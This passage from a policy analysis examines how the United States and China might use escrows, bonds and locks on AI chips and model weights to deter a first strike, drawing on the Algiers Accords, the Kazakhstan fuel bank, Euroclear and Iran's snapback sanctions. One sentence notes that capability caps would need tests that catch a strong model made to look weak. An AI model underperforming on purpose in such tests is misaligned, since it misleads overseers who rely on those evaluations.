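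Layered control works well for a lock because a lock requires the rival's consent. In a bond, it would give the depositor a vote on its own punishment. If the body did nothing when its members disagreed, the depositor could vote against forfeiture after a breach and keep using its chips. If the chips stopped whenever the members disagreed, the rival could shut them down without any breach.

The right to destroy devices is also dangerous when the deposit serves as a bond, because the rival could inflict a loss of more than $100 billion on a depositor that had kept its word. The states could instead let each side wipe data but not damage the chips. The depositor could then protect its secrets in an emergency, and the rival could not easily ruin the deposit.

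A joint body could avoid deadlock by adding neutral members. The tribunal that the United States and Iran set up in 1981 has nine members, of whom each country appoints three and the other three come from other countries. The neutral members can decide a case when the two sides disagree, which also makes them obvious targets for bribes or threats. The rivals would need a way to fill the neutral seats even if one of them refused to cooperate. Otherwise, that state could block a decision by never agreeing on a neutral member.

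Neither side could easily take over a jointly run site in secret, because both would have staff there. The 2005 expert group similarly said that a multinational staff at a nuclear plant may make it harder for the host to seize the plant and make weapons. But staff could only raise the alarm or disable equipment. The rival's engineers could not hold the building for long against the depositor's army.

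If the rival refused to agree to a return, the depositor could wipe its data but could not get its chips out. A state that feared this would prefer to appoint neutral members before it shipped anything.

### An automatic device

A machine can't be bribed and doesn't need a majority to act. Patell and Guest discuss "automatic degradation", which would lock or damage important American assets after credible evidence of an American first strike. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts power to crucial military data centres. The operating licences described earlier are also partly automatic.

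An attacker would instead try to corrupt the designers or fool the sensors. Patell and Guest examine this problem for "active shields", proposed weapons that could fire only in response to aggression. The owner would want to make the weapon detect a false attack so that the owner could strike first, and an adversary would want to keep a real attack from being detected. Each side might also argue for a test that it secretly knew how to fool. Patell and Guest think a test of a weapon's location would be easier to agree on and protect than a test of who started a war.

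An escrow device could reliably check whether a chip had left its enclosure or whether enough people had signed an order, but not whether an unexplained power failure in the rival's capital was an attack by the depositor. People would therefore have to make the difficult decisions, and the device would carry them out.

The rivals would also need to protect the keys used to give the device orders. Harack and colleagues mention key-control ceremonies, which the operators of the internet's address system already use. Several people must meet at a guarded site and follow a fixed procedure in front of witnesses before anyone can use the master key. Two states could invite each other's officials to a similar ceremony, but a missile could still destroy the site or kill the people travelling to it.

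If a faulty device failed to release the deposit, the owner would have no custodian to negotiate with or sue. A group of people with a spare key could release it, but they would then have a custodian's power, and both rivals would try to influence them.

### Host agreements in Kazakhstan and Luxembourg

An organisation, a joint body or a device needs a host that will not interfere with it. A useful model is the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, a reserve of reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply fails. It held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation* (2023). The IAEA owns the uranium, and a Kazakh company stores it at an industrial plant.

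The host agreement, which appears in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), gives the uranium strong legal protection:

- Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate the IAEA's property, even by passing a new law.
- Its officials need the IAEA director general's consent to enter the store, except for safety inspections and emergencies. The operator must record these visits and report them to the IAEA.
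- The IAEA may install its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment, while Kazakhstan provides the guards.
- If negotiations fail, three arbitrators settle disputes. Each side chooses one and those two choose the third. If either step takes more than six months, the president of the International Court of Justice can make the choice.

The IAEA pays Kazakhstan one euro a year for storage, and Kazakhstan bears most of the cost. If a breach by Kazakhstan forces the bank to leave the country, Kazakhstan also has to pay for the move.

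The agreement came into force on 31 January 2017 for ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless either side gives a year's notice. A host could therefore legally end the arrangement when the rival most needed it. An agreement on AI chips might need a longer notice period, or a rule that the chips move directly to another neutral host.

Moving them could be difficult. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the IAEA signed a transit agreement with Russia in June 2015, before it signed the host agreement. A landlocked country could be a poor place for a deposit if one of its neighbours was the depositor or the rival.

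Under an agreement signed with Luxembourg in 2017, Estonia keeps copies of important government databases on its own servers in a Luxembourg data centre, known as a "data embassy". Estonia feared that a cyberattack or an invasion could destroy its government's records, many of which exist only in digital form. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the building without permission, and the servers are immune from search and seizure. The two governments had to write these rules themselves because the data embassy is not a full embassy with diplomats, so they could not rely on the existing treaty on diplomatic relations.

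Because a data embassy protects property from its host, a state that put its chips in one could break its promise to a rival and still have a legal right to the chips. A bond works only if somebody can take the deposit, so its host agreement would need to protect the deposit from ordinary searches, taxes and lawsuits but allow forfeiture after a breach. Locked weights would not need this exception, because they can't be used without the rival's key.

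Alternatively, the custodian could own the chips, as the IAEA owns the uranium, and lease them to the depositor for as long as it kept its promise. After a breach, the custodian would end the lease without having to confiscate a foreign state's property. The depositor would have to transfer ownership for little or no money, since a full purchase price would compensate it in advance for most of what it was supposed to lose by breaking its promise.

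### Russia's money at Euroclear

Without a prior agreement, taking a state's property is legally much harder than freezing it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union froze about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank. Most of it was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Russia could no longer use the money but still owned it.

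The main legal obstacle to confiscation is state immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally may not judge another country or seize its property. The protection is particularly strong for central banks. Lawyers disagree about whether it also applies when a government takes the property by law or decree, without a court. Some argue that confiscation would be a lawful countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that is permitted in response to another state's illegal act. But the UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2001 that states should, as far as possible, choose countermeasures they can reverse. Confiscation is harder to reverse than a freeze because the government may have spent the money.

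The EU found a partial solution in 2024, when it began taking most of the profit that Euroclear earned by reinvesting the frozen cash, arguing that this profit did not belong to Russia. In December 2025 it considered using the frozen money itself to support a large loan to Ukraine. Belgium objected that it might have to repay Russia if a court later ruled against the plan, and it wanted the other members to share the risk without limit. The EU decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the financial markets instead, and reserved the right to use Russia's assets for repayment. Russia's central bank had meanwhile sued Euroclear in a Moscow court for about $230 billion.

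The EU also changed who could release the money. Previously, its members had to renew the freeze every six months by a unanimous vote, so one government could have ended it. In December 2025 they made the freeze indefinite under emergency powers that did not require unanimity. Two rivals should look closely at such rules before they choose a custodian, because if forfeiture of a bond depends on regular unanimous votes, a single voter friendly to the depositor can block it.

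An escrow could avoid much of this dispute because the depositor would consent beforehand. The UN Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property (2004) is not in force, but lawyers often consult it on immunity. It allows courts to enforce a judgment against a state's property if the state has expressly agreed, or if it has set the property aside to satisfy the claim in question. Russia did neither with its reserves. A treaty could do both for a deposit and name the body whose decision would trigger forfeiture.

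The rival may not need confiscation, because chips become obsolete in a few years, whereas money keeps most of its value through a long freeze. If the host cut off the depositor's access to its chips for four years, the depositor would lose nearly all of their useful life. The host could still restore access within the first few weeks if it had made a mistake.

State immunity also doesn't cover everything a state might deposit. Private companies own most American AI chips, and a host that seized them would face claims under property law and investment treaties, many of which require compensation for expropriation. If the host had to pay the companies the full value of the chips, it would bear much of the cost of the American government's breach. The companies would therefore have to give up their right to compensation from the host before shipping the chips, and they would probably want the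 American government to promise compensation instead.

### American export controls

The United States already decides where many of the best AI chips may go, since companies need an export licence to send them to some countries. The Department of Commerce can change these requirements fairly quickly, as it did for the UAE in July 2026. A licence or an exemption could therefore be enough to let American companies send chips to a neutral host.

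A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also covers remote access to AI chips, which had allowed Chinese laboratories to use American chips without importing them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A bond whose chips only the American owner used should not need a licence, but a neutral data centre where both rivals pooled their chips probably would.

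Inspections could require a licence too. Under American rules, letting a foreign citizen see something that reveals how a technology works can count as exporting it, even if nothing leaves the country. Chinese inspectors who opened a server to look for hidden devices might learn controlled details of the chip's design. The department would have to license the inspections or limit them to parts that revealed nothing important.

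The rules for weights are less settled. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department can still require a licence for particular exports by writing to the company.

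Encryption may make it easier to store weights abroad when they count as controlled technology. American rules do not treat sending properly encrypted technology abroad as an export if nobody else can decrypt it on the way, but the exception excludes deliberate storage in China. An American company might therefore be able to store encrypted weights in Switzerland without a licence, but not in China. Giving a foreign state the key would count as an export wherever the weights were stored. For a conditional transfer to China, the United States would have to authorise the release when it made the agreement, because a government that had just broken its promise would not approve a licence.

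The same problem affects any bond that relies on a licence alone. A later administration could revoke the licence, order companies to bring their chips home or forbid them to send replacements. If it did this before the breach, the rival would have to decide whether it was a warning or an ordinary trade dispute.

### Private property and the power to make an agreement

The American government can't simply send companies' chips abroad. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he couldn't do this without authority from Congress. A president who ordered Amazon or Microsoft to deposit millions of chips would face the same objection.

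The Constitution also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. For the 4 million chips in the earlier example, this compensation would be about $125 billion. The government might not have to pay this unless the chips were lost, but the companies would want a guarantee and some payment for the inconvenience. Officials generally can't promise money that Congress has not approved, so a large compulsory bond would need a statute.

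To carry out the Algiers Accords, President Carter used existing laws to cancel court orders that American companies had obtained against Iranian assets in the United States, so that the money could go into escrow and to Iran. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), relying on a law that gave the president power over foreign assets in an emergency and on Congress's long acceptance of similar settlements. It did not decide whether companies could claim compensation for the suspension of their lawsuits. The case would be a weak precedent for depositing American chips, because the property belonged to Iran.

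The president could make the agreement with China in three ways. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. The president could also ask both houses of Congress to approve the agreement by simple majority, as President Nixon did for a 1972 agreement that limited Soviet and American missiles. An executive agreement needs no vote but must stay within the president's existing powers.

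An executive agreement would probably be too weak for a large escrow. A federal arms control law bars the government from committing the country to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with authority from Congress. AI chips are not obviously armaments, but opponents in Congress would have good reason to cite this law against an escrow intended to stop the United States from using a military advantage.

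Even a treaty would not prevent a later president from withdrawing. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. The rival is better protected if the chips are already abroad and the host agreement stays in force after the depositor withdraws. A change in American law would not remove the host's right to take the chips under its own law.

### Chinese export controls and data law

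China would face similar questions if it made a deposit. Its Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020, lets the government restrict exports of goods, technology and related data on national security grounds. China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely. In August 2020 it added algorithms that recommend content to users, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. A Chinese company might therefore need permission to place the methods behind its best models with a foreign custodian.

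Data could be harder to deposit than weights. China requires companies to pass a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. A custodian would need some of the training data to rerun part of a training run, and a foreign court might need the same data to examine a dispute over the deposit. Both problems would be easier to solve if the checks took place in China, but the rival would then have to trust a site on Chinese territory.

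The Chinese government could approve these exports more easily than a company could, and it faces fewer domestic checks on its power to make companies cooperate. Some treaties need ratification by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The United States may also worry that a government able to make such a commitment easily could change its rules just as easily.

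China might also need American permission to make its deposit. American export controls still apply to an American chip after its sale, including when its owner sends it from one foreign country to another. Chinese companies would probably need a licence from Washington to deposit Nvidia chips in a neutral country. The United States could refuse the licence and then complain that China had not made its deposit. An agreement should include these licences from the start, or China should deposit chips designed and made by its own companies.

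### What needs a licence, a statute or a treaty

The table shows the legal steps that the United States would probably need for each part of an escrow. These steps apply only if Congress has not forbidden the export. In late 2026 Congress was considering stricter limits on chip exports to China, and if a statute banned those exports, the Commerce Department could not license them.

| Step | Likely legal basis |
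|---|---|
| A company voluntarily sends chips to a neutral country | An export licence, if the destination requires one |
| Chinese inspectors examine the chips | An export licence, if they could learn controlled technology |
| A Chinese company uses chips at a shared site | An export licence |
| China receives the key to an American model | An export licence, issued in advance |
| The government makes companies deposit chips | A statute |
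| The government guarantees compensation for lost chips | A statute that provides the money |
| Manufacturers must fit a mechanism that lets a rival stop their chips | A statute |
| The host protects the deposit but may take it after a breach | A treaty with the host, and probably a law in the host country |
| The United States makes a binding promise to China and consents to forfeiture | A treaty, or an agreement that Congress approves |

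An American company could volunteer for a small trial, placing a few thousand older chips in a neutral country under an ordinary export licence. Its contract could let the host country cut off access under agreed conditions, and the company could insure itself against a mistake. The trial would test the inspections, the locks and the host's willingness to act, although the possible loss would be too small to restrain the United States.

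## Judging a breach, returning the deposit and enforcing its loss

The agreement must define a breach so that a custodian with the legal right to take a deposit knows when to take it. However, the acts the rival fears most are not the easiest to define.

### Which acts count as a breach

If the depositor breaches the escrow itself, for example by removing chips from the neutral site or expelling the inspectors, people at the site will notice within hours. But the rival wants the escrow because it fears something else, such as a disarming first strike. Patell and Guest use "first strike" for any attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, with or without nuclear weapons.

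Such an attack is hard to describe in advance. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2014 defined a "significant armed conflict" as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. Patell and Guest point out that an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and finish much sooner. An escrow that used this definition would fail to cover the kind of attack it was meant to deter.

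Governments also interpret definitions in their own favour. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities" under the law that limits how long a president can fight without Congress's approval. The Trump administration justified its 2025 strikes on Iran partly as the defence of another country, and a depositor could describe an attack on its rival in the same way.

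Covert operations are even harder to judge, because the government that orders them intends to hide its role. If a cyberattack disabled the rival's launch network, the custodian might see only an unexplained fault. The rival might know who was responsible but refuse to prove it, since the proof could expose its spies.

The states would also have to decide whether gaining access to a network counts as a breach, or only using that access to cause damage. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies link to the Chinese government, has broken into American infrastructure and stayed there, apparently to prepare for a possible conflict. If access counted, both states might be in breach on the first day, but the custodian might find out too late to help if only damage did.

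The agreement could avoid some of these arguments by listing visible acts, such as blocking inspectors for more than two weeks, that lead to forfeiture whatever the depositor's intentions. But visible acts can have innocent causes. After the attacks on Iran in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their own safety, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). An escrow would need a rule for inspectors who leave because of a war that the depositor did not start.

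### Why weapons designed with AI escape the escrow

Forfeiting the deposit, like locking a model, does not take away what the depositor's AI has already invented. A depositor could build 10,000 AI-designed missile interceptors without touching the deposit or attacking anybody. If it later threatened its rival, losing its chips would punish it but would not disable the interceptors.

The agreement would therefore have to treat some weapons as breaches in themselves. Aarne and Petrie think states could ban technologies that would foreseeably undermine nuclear deterrence, such as advanced missile defence, which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted by treaty in 1972. Technologies that nobody has foreseen would be much harder to ban, because inspectors would have to monitor all of a country's research. Such monitoring might become less impractical if AI systems did most of the research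 on chips that inspectors could check, but it would still be very intrusive. It could also block useful science, because the same discovery may lead to a medicine or a weapon.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that states could keep their armed forces at roughly their current size, for example by promising not to build huge fleets of drones. Inspectors can count drones and interceptors more easily than ideas, and factories take time to make them, so the custodian could act before the deposit became irrelevant. This seems the most practical definition of a breach for physical weapons. It would not cover cyberattacks or better military planning, which may need no new equipment, and a state might get around it by converting civilian drones for war.

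### Who decides, and how quickly

If several judges decide whether a state has committed a breach, the number of votes needed for forfeiture affects both the chance of taking a compliant state's deposit and the chance of returning the deposit after a breach. Suppose five judges each have an independent 80 per cent chance of being right.

| Votes needed for forfeiture | Chance of punishing a real breach | Chance of punishing an innocent depositor |
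|---|---|---|
| One of five | Over 99.9% | 67% |
| Three of five | 94% | 6% |
| All five | 33% | 0.03% |

Majority rule works best in this example. Real judges would not be independent, since they would see much of the same evidence and face pressure from the same governments.

Arbitrators could examine the evidence more carefully, but they might take too long. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) describes the dispute procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. A joint commission had 15 days to settle a complaint, foreign ministers had another 15, and an advisory board then had 15 days to give an opinion, which the commission had five more days to consider. The complaint could then go to the UN Security Council for up to 30 days, making 80 days in all. A depositor that started a 90-day training run on the day of the complaint would be almost finished by then.

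An automatic trigger could act within seconds, but only on facts that a device can measure. The states could combine it with a panel of judges by letting the custodian cut off access immediately for a short period while the judges took longer to decide on forfeiture. The temporary cut-off would still hurt an innocent depositor, so the agreement would need to limit how long it could last and how often the rival could request one.

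### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the Iran nuclear deal, contained a trigger that governments have used. Known as "snapback", it would restore the sanctions on Iran that the Council had lifted. Iran had not deposited anything, but it stood to lose the sanctions relief if it broke its promises, as it would lose a bond.

The resolution, whose text the United Nations published, set out these steps:

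1. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance".
2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. If the Council did not adopt it, the old sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.
4. The complaining state could stop the process by reporting that the two sides had resolved the issue.

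A permanent member of the Council can normally use its veto to prevent sanctions, but here it could use it to end sanctions relief, which Sedehi calls a "reverse veto". Russia and China could not protect Iran by blocking a decision, because the sanctions would return if the Council decided nothing.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue sanctions relief (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. A Russian and Chinese attempt to extend the relief failed a week later by the same vote (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The European governments say the sanctions returned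 at the end of 27 September.

The trigger would have expired three weeks later, on 18 October. An expiry date gives a state a reason to use a trigger while it still can, even if talks might succeed with more time. A trigger for an escrow should therefore last as long as the deposit does.

### The dispute over whether the trigger was valid

Russia, China and Iran said that the sanctions had never returned. Sedehi sets out their three objections:

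- The European states had not negotiated in good faith. Iran had agreed on new inspection arrangements with the IAEA on 9 September, but the Europeans went ahead anyway.
- They had skipped the earlier stages of the dispute procedure. They began that procedure in 2020, but the joint commission never met to consider the complaint.
- They had broken their own promises to help Iran trade after the United States left the deal, so they had lost the right to punish Iran.

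The second objection was awkward for the Europeans, who had used the same argument against Iran when it reduced its own compliance. In a letter summarised in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), they replied that the deal's coordinator had confirmed the start of the procedure in January 2020. The third objection looks legally weaker, since Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has generally been reluctant to accept such arguments.

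The dispute did not stop the trigger from taking effect, but it weakened oversight of the sanctions. The committee that oversees them works by consensus, so any member can block its decisions and even its agenda. The UN secretary-general proposed members for a panel of experts to monitor violations, but the Council never approved them. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 Council members voted for it, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

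Sanctions are especially easy to obstruct because many governments have to keep enforcing them. A custodian that already held the chips could carry out a forfeiture by itself in a day, but it would still have to know whose account to believe. When UN staff updated the sanctions committee's website to show that the measures were back in force, Russia complained that they were taking sides. An escrow agreement should name one body that can tell the custodian whether a notification is valid, and set a deadline for its answer. It should also list every step that must come first, so that nobody can reopen the question afterwards.

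### How many alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate system would produce mostly false alarms if breaches were rare. Suppose the chance of a breach in any year is 1 per cent, and that inspectors detect 95 per cent of breaches and have a 2 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a year without one.

Of 10,000 such years, 100 would include a breach, and the inspectors would detect 95 of them. They would also raise false alarms in 198 of the other 9,900 years. Only 95 of the 293 alarms, about 32 per cent, would be genuine. A custodian that destroyed the deposit after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

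A second check would help a great deal if it were independent of the first. If it had the same error rates, and the custodian acted only when both checks raised an alarm, about 96 per cent of the custodian's actions would be justified, though it would catch 90 per cent of breaches instead of 95. But two checks that rely on the same sensor or informant are not independent, and one lie could make both wrong.

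The rival might also create false alarms on purpose, particularly if it would receive the deposit. The depositor would want to hide real breaches. Patell and Guest suggest that jamming a message may often be easier than forging one with a valid digital signature. But with radar or seismic sensors, adding a false signal may be easier than completely suppressing a real one. The designers should therefore consider which type of deception each sensor makes easier.

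A penalty that does little harm to an honest depositor can be imposed with less certainty that a breach occurred. In an example from Aarne and Petrie, a state reports that some of its chips are missing, and inspectors can't tell whether it lost them or sent them to a secret data centre. If the chips need operating licences, the other side can refuse to renew the licences for the missing chips. An honest state loses nothing more, since it no longer has the chips, while a dishonest one loses the use of them.

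### When the depositor gets its deposit back

Even if nobody makes a mistake, a fixed return date lets an aggressive depositor wait until it gets its deposit back and then attack. Knowing this, the rival might attack before the depositor becomes too strong.

Returning the deposit in instalments would deter the depositor from seeking domination only if its gain from domination fell at least as fast as the deposit, perhaps because the rival was catching up. Suppose the depositor would gain 300 from domination and has deposited 300, to be returned in ten yearly payments of 30. If the gain stays at 300, domination is worth more than the remaining deposit of 270 after the first payment.

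Patell and Guest offer two solutions. The first is the permanent bond of usable chips described earlier, which has no final day for the depositor to wait for. But if the depositor could recover its chips by giving a year's notice of withdrawal from the agreement, the end of that year would be a final day. To avoid this, the depositor would have to forfeit the chips even if it withdrew lawfully, which would make governments more reluctant to sign.

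The second solution is to return the deposit a fixed time after the depositor's AI reaches an agreed level of ability. The countdown then starts when the danger begins, whereas a calendar date might arrive before the depositor had gained much of an advantage and leave the rival unprotected later. Patell and Guest think the rival could use the countdown to negotiate a new international order or improve its own AI.

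A depositor that wanted its property back would have a reason to claim that it had reached the threshold before it had, so the test would have to be one that a weaker model could not pass. The length of the wait is also hard to set, because no one can be sure how far behind the rival will be. Suppose the deposit returns five years after the depositor reaches the threshold. If the rival is two years behind, it reaches the threshold three years before the deposit returns. But if AI speeds up the depositor's research and the gap grows to six years, the deposit returns a year before the rival reaches the threshold.

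The states could instead return the deposit once the rival also reached the threshold. The rival would then be tempted to hide its progress in order to keep the leader's deposit in escrow, so inspectors would have to test both countries' models.

Because chips and models age quickly, getting the old deposit back may matter less to the depositor than no longer having to add to it. The depositor would mainly regain the freedom to keep all its new chips at home, or to use its new models without the rival's consent. The rival should therefore judge a return date by when the duties to deposit new chips or seek consent end.

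### What happens to a forfeited deposit

Once the judges find a breach, the custodian can do four things with the deposit. The times in the table are rough estimates for a site that has prepared in advance.

| Method | Time needed | Can the custodian correct a mistake? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout | Minutes, or until licences expire | Yes | The depositor may recover the chips intact |
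| Seizure | Hours or days | Yes, if it still has the chips | The new owner gains from a false accusation |
| Destruction | Minutes or days | No | The depositor has nothing left to lose |
| Transfer to the rival | Seconds for a key, weeks for chips | No, if the deposit is a model | The rival gains from a false accusation |

Lockout is a sensible first step because the custodian can reverse it. If the judges confirm the breach, the custodian can seize or destroy the chips. With locked weights, the rival only has to keep withholding its key.

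The rival would want to watch any destruction of the chips, since a bribed custodian might report that it had destroyed them but send them back to the depositor. The MIRI draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would forbid states from destroying AI chips without supervision. Keeping the chips in fewer sites, as the draft also proposes, would make forfeiture quicker but also make the chips easier for the depositor to attack.

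Forfeiture could also harm customers, such as a hospital that depends on chips its government has just forfeited. When the sanctions on Iran returned, Resolution 2231 protected contracts that companies had already signed, as long as the work complied with the deal and the sanctions. An escrow could similarly give civilian customers a few weeks to move their work elsewhere. The custodian would have to ensure that the depositor did not use this time to copy data or finish a training run.

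Once a depositor has lost its whole deposit, the escrow gives it no further reason to comply. Resolution 2231 recorded Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side of the nuclear deal. An escrow agreement could therefore set smaller losses for smaller breaches. If a depositor lost 400,000 of its 4 million chips for blocking inspectors, it would still have 3.6 million to protect. At the 2025 price used earlier, the lost chips would be worth about $12.5 billion. But a rich state might treat that loss as a fee for keeping inspectors away.

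### Taking the deposit back by force

A state strong enough to dominate its rival may also be strong enough to recover its deposit. Patell and Guest reply that the custodian could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival. If the depositor attacked the rival first, it would lose its chips. If it seized the chips first, the rival would be warned and could disperse its forces or raise their alert level. To avoid both problems, the depositor would have to strike the rival and the custodian at almost the same moment.

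Suppose the depositor has a 90 per cent chance of disarming the rival and a 70 per cent chance of capturing the escrow site intact. If the two chances are independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing both. If there are four such sites and it wants all of them, its chance of disarming the rival and capturing every site falls to 22 per cent. But a flaw in the software that controls all four sites could let it capture them all at once.

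Hacking may be a greater danger than soldiers. A depositor that uses its chips remotely has a permanent, lawful connection to the site and could spend months looking for a way to disable the destruction system. The custodian could reduce this risk by keeping that system off the network and requiring people to operate it by hand. It could also test the system regularly on a few old chips.

If an attack might kill the staff before they could act, the custodian could install a switch that destroyed the chips unless somebody reset it every few hours. The depositor would then gain nothing by killing the staff. But an earthquake or a long power cut could trigger the switch and destroy more than $100 billion worth of chips even though nobody had broken a promise. The switch could instead cut off access to the chips for a month, but an attacker that held the site for longer might recover them.

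Destroying the deposit would ensure that the depositor suffered the loss it had accepted when it joined, but would not save the rival. A government willing to take that loss would have no reason to attack the custodian. The threat of destruction therefore helps only if the bond is already large enough.

### Automatic degradation

The automatic degradation that Patell and Guest describe as punishment for an American first strike would need no custodian. A device might lock or gradually disable AI systems, weapons or parts of the financial system, all of which could stay on American territory. They cite the return of sanctions under Resolution 2231 as a partial precedent for automatic punishment.

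The designers would have to decide how fast the punishment took effect and how long it lasted. Suppose a data centre lost 10 per cent of its remaining capacity each day. It would have 48 per cent left after a week and 4 per cent after a month, so people would have several days to correct a mistake. But it would still have 90 per cent of its capacity when a one-day attack ended. A faster punishment would be more useful against a first strike but also more dangerous after a false alarm.

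An emergency override would create a similar difficulty. The Security Council could have stopped the return of sanctions by adopting a resolution, and Patell and Guest are unsure whether automatic degradation should have an equivalent. Nobody could stop a disastrous mistake without an override, but a state that had gained a decisive advantage might force or trick the people in charge of the override into using it.

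A false alarm would also be more dangerous here than in an ordinary bond, because it could disable American defences. An enemy that learned to forge evidence of a first strike could shut down military data centres and then attack. The United States would therefore demand very strong proof before the device acted. That would make it easier for an American government to carry out a real first strike without triggering the device. These risks seem a strong reason to begin with assets the country could lose for a few weeks without becoming defenceless.

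The device would also cover only the systems connected to it. The United States could train new models or build new weapons without connecting them, though Patell and Guest note that the cost of replacing so much would discourage this. More speculatively, they suggest that building such systems could set off the punishment. Inspectors would then have to find secret projects before they were finished, and a mistaken report about one could disable compliant systems.

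## Whether the United States and China could agree

The United States and China would sign an escrow agreement only if each government expected to be better off with it. Their interests would depend on which country was ahead in AI when they negotiated, and by how much.

### What the leader and the laggard would gain and give up

The United States is more likely than China to lead in AI, because its companies own most of the world's AI chips. If it led, escrow would make a Chinese attack on its data centres less likely and give China less reason to rush out poorly tested systems. But the United States would have to let foreign inspectors near its most valuable computers and, under a bond, risk losing part of its computing capacity. It would also give up the option of dominating China, though that would matter only to an aggressive government.

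As the laggard, China would gain some protection against a rival that it might soon be unable to resist. It would probably deposit less than the United States but take the bigger risk, because it would give up its best chance to stop the American lead. The United States might also want China to promise not to sabotage American data centres or steal American models, and to back that promise with a deposit of its own.

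Beijing may fear American companies as well as the American government. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. A deposit that covered only the government's own chips would therefore do little to reassure China.

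The positions would reverse if China took the lead, perhaps by finding a much better training method or building power stations faster. Washington would then want the inspections, and Beijing would worry about its secrets. Neither government can be sure whether it will lead, which is a reason to agree early on terms that apply to whoever does. A state that demanded that the leader's chips be confiscated would have to accept the same rule if it took the lead itself.

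### A balance of power or only sovereignty

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of guarantee that states could give each other. A balance of power guarantee would keep AI from greatly changing the relative strength of the major states. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leading state get as far ahead as it could, as long as it did not threaten its rivals' independence, particularly by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

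Sharing models or giving each side a veto could preserve a balance of power. States could also cap the size of models or the computation used to train them. Inspectors could check such caps fairly easily, but algorithms would keep improving, and a state with more chips could run more AI researchers to improve them. A cap on each state's total computing capacity would limit this use of AI to improve AI. A cap on what models can do would address the danger more directly, but it would require tests that catch developers who make a strong model look weak.

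As a sovereignty guarantee, the leader could promise not to use powerful new weapons for attack. This promise would also protect countries without nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie speculate that developers could train the AI in military drones to refuse offensive missions, and that special hardware could let other states check this. They admit that attack and defence are hard to tell apart. For example, a strike on a missile launcher in enemy territory might be either.

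Leaders would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, because they could keep most of the benefits of further progress, but a laggard has good reason to want more. Suppose the two economies start out equal, and AI makes the leader's grow by 30 per cent a year while the laggard's grows by 5 per cent. After ten years the leader's economy is more than eight times as large. If somebody then invents a weapon that the negotiators did not foresee, the laggard has little left to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect laggards to use their military and economic leverage early to demand a balance of power.

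A bond mainly supports a sovereignty guarantee, since the leader stays ahead and would lose its chips only by breaking its promise. A lock on the leader's best models is closer to a balance of power guarantee. A conditional transfer would let the leader stay ahead as long as it kept its word. If it broke its word, the transfer would be meant to restore the balance.

The United States might therefore offer a bond when China wanted a lock. It could improve the offer by giving China access to American models, so that the Chinese economy did not fall so far behind. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests subsidised access for states that agree not to develop leading models themselves. China would probably refuse that condition if, as Salib argues, it will not accept a permanent second place. Unconditional access would appeal more to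 China, but it would reduce the United States' lead.

### Why the timing is awkward

A leader has little reason to agree when its lead is either small or decisive. Suppose escrow would halve the chance of an attack on a restrained leader, and that inspections, lost secrets and other burdens would amount to a loss of 5 for that leader. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

| Leader's position | Chance of attack without escrow | Cost of war to the leader | Expected saving from escrow | Is it worth 5? |
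|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead | 4% | 100 | 2 | No |
| Large lead, not yet decisive | 30% | 100 | 15 | Yes |
| Decisive lead | 10% | 20 | 1 | No |

A state with a small lead in AI may doubt that anyone could gain a decisive advantage, or that its rival would start a war to prevent one. Once its lead is decisive, it has less to fear from an attack. The time between these two stages could be too short to build a neutral data centre, let alone to fit new hardware to millions of chips.

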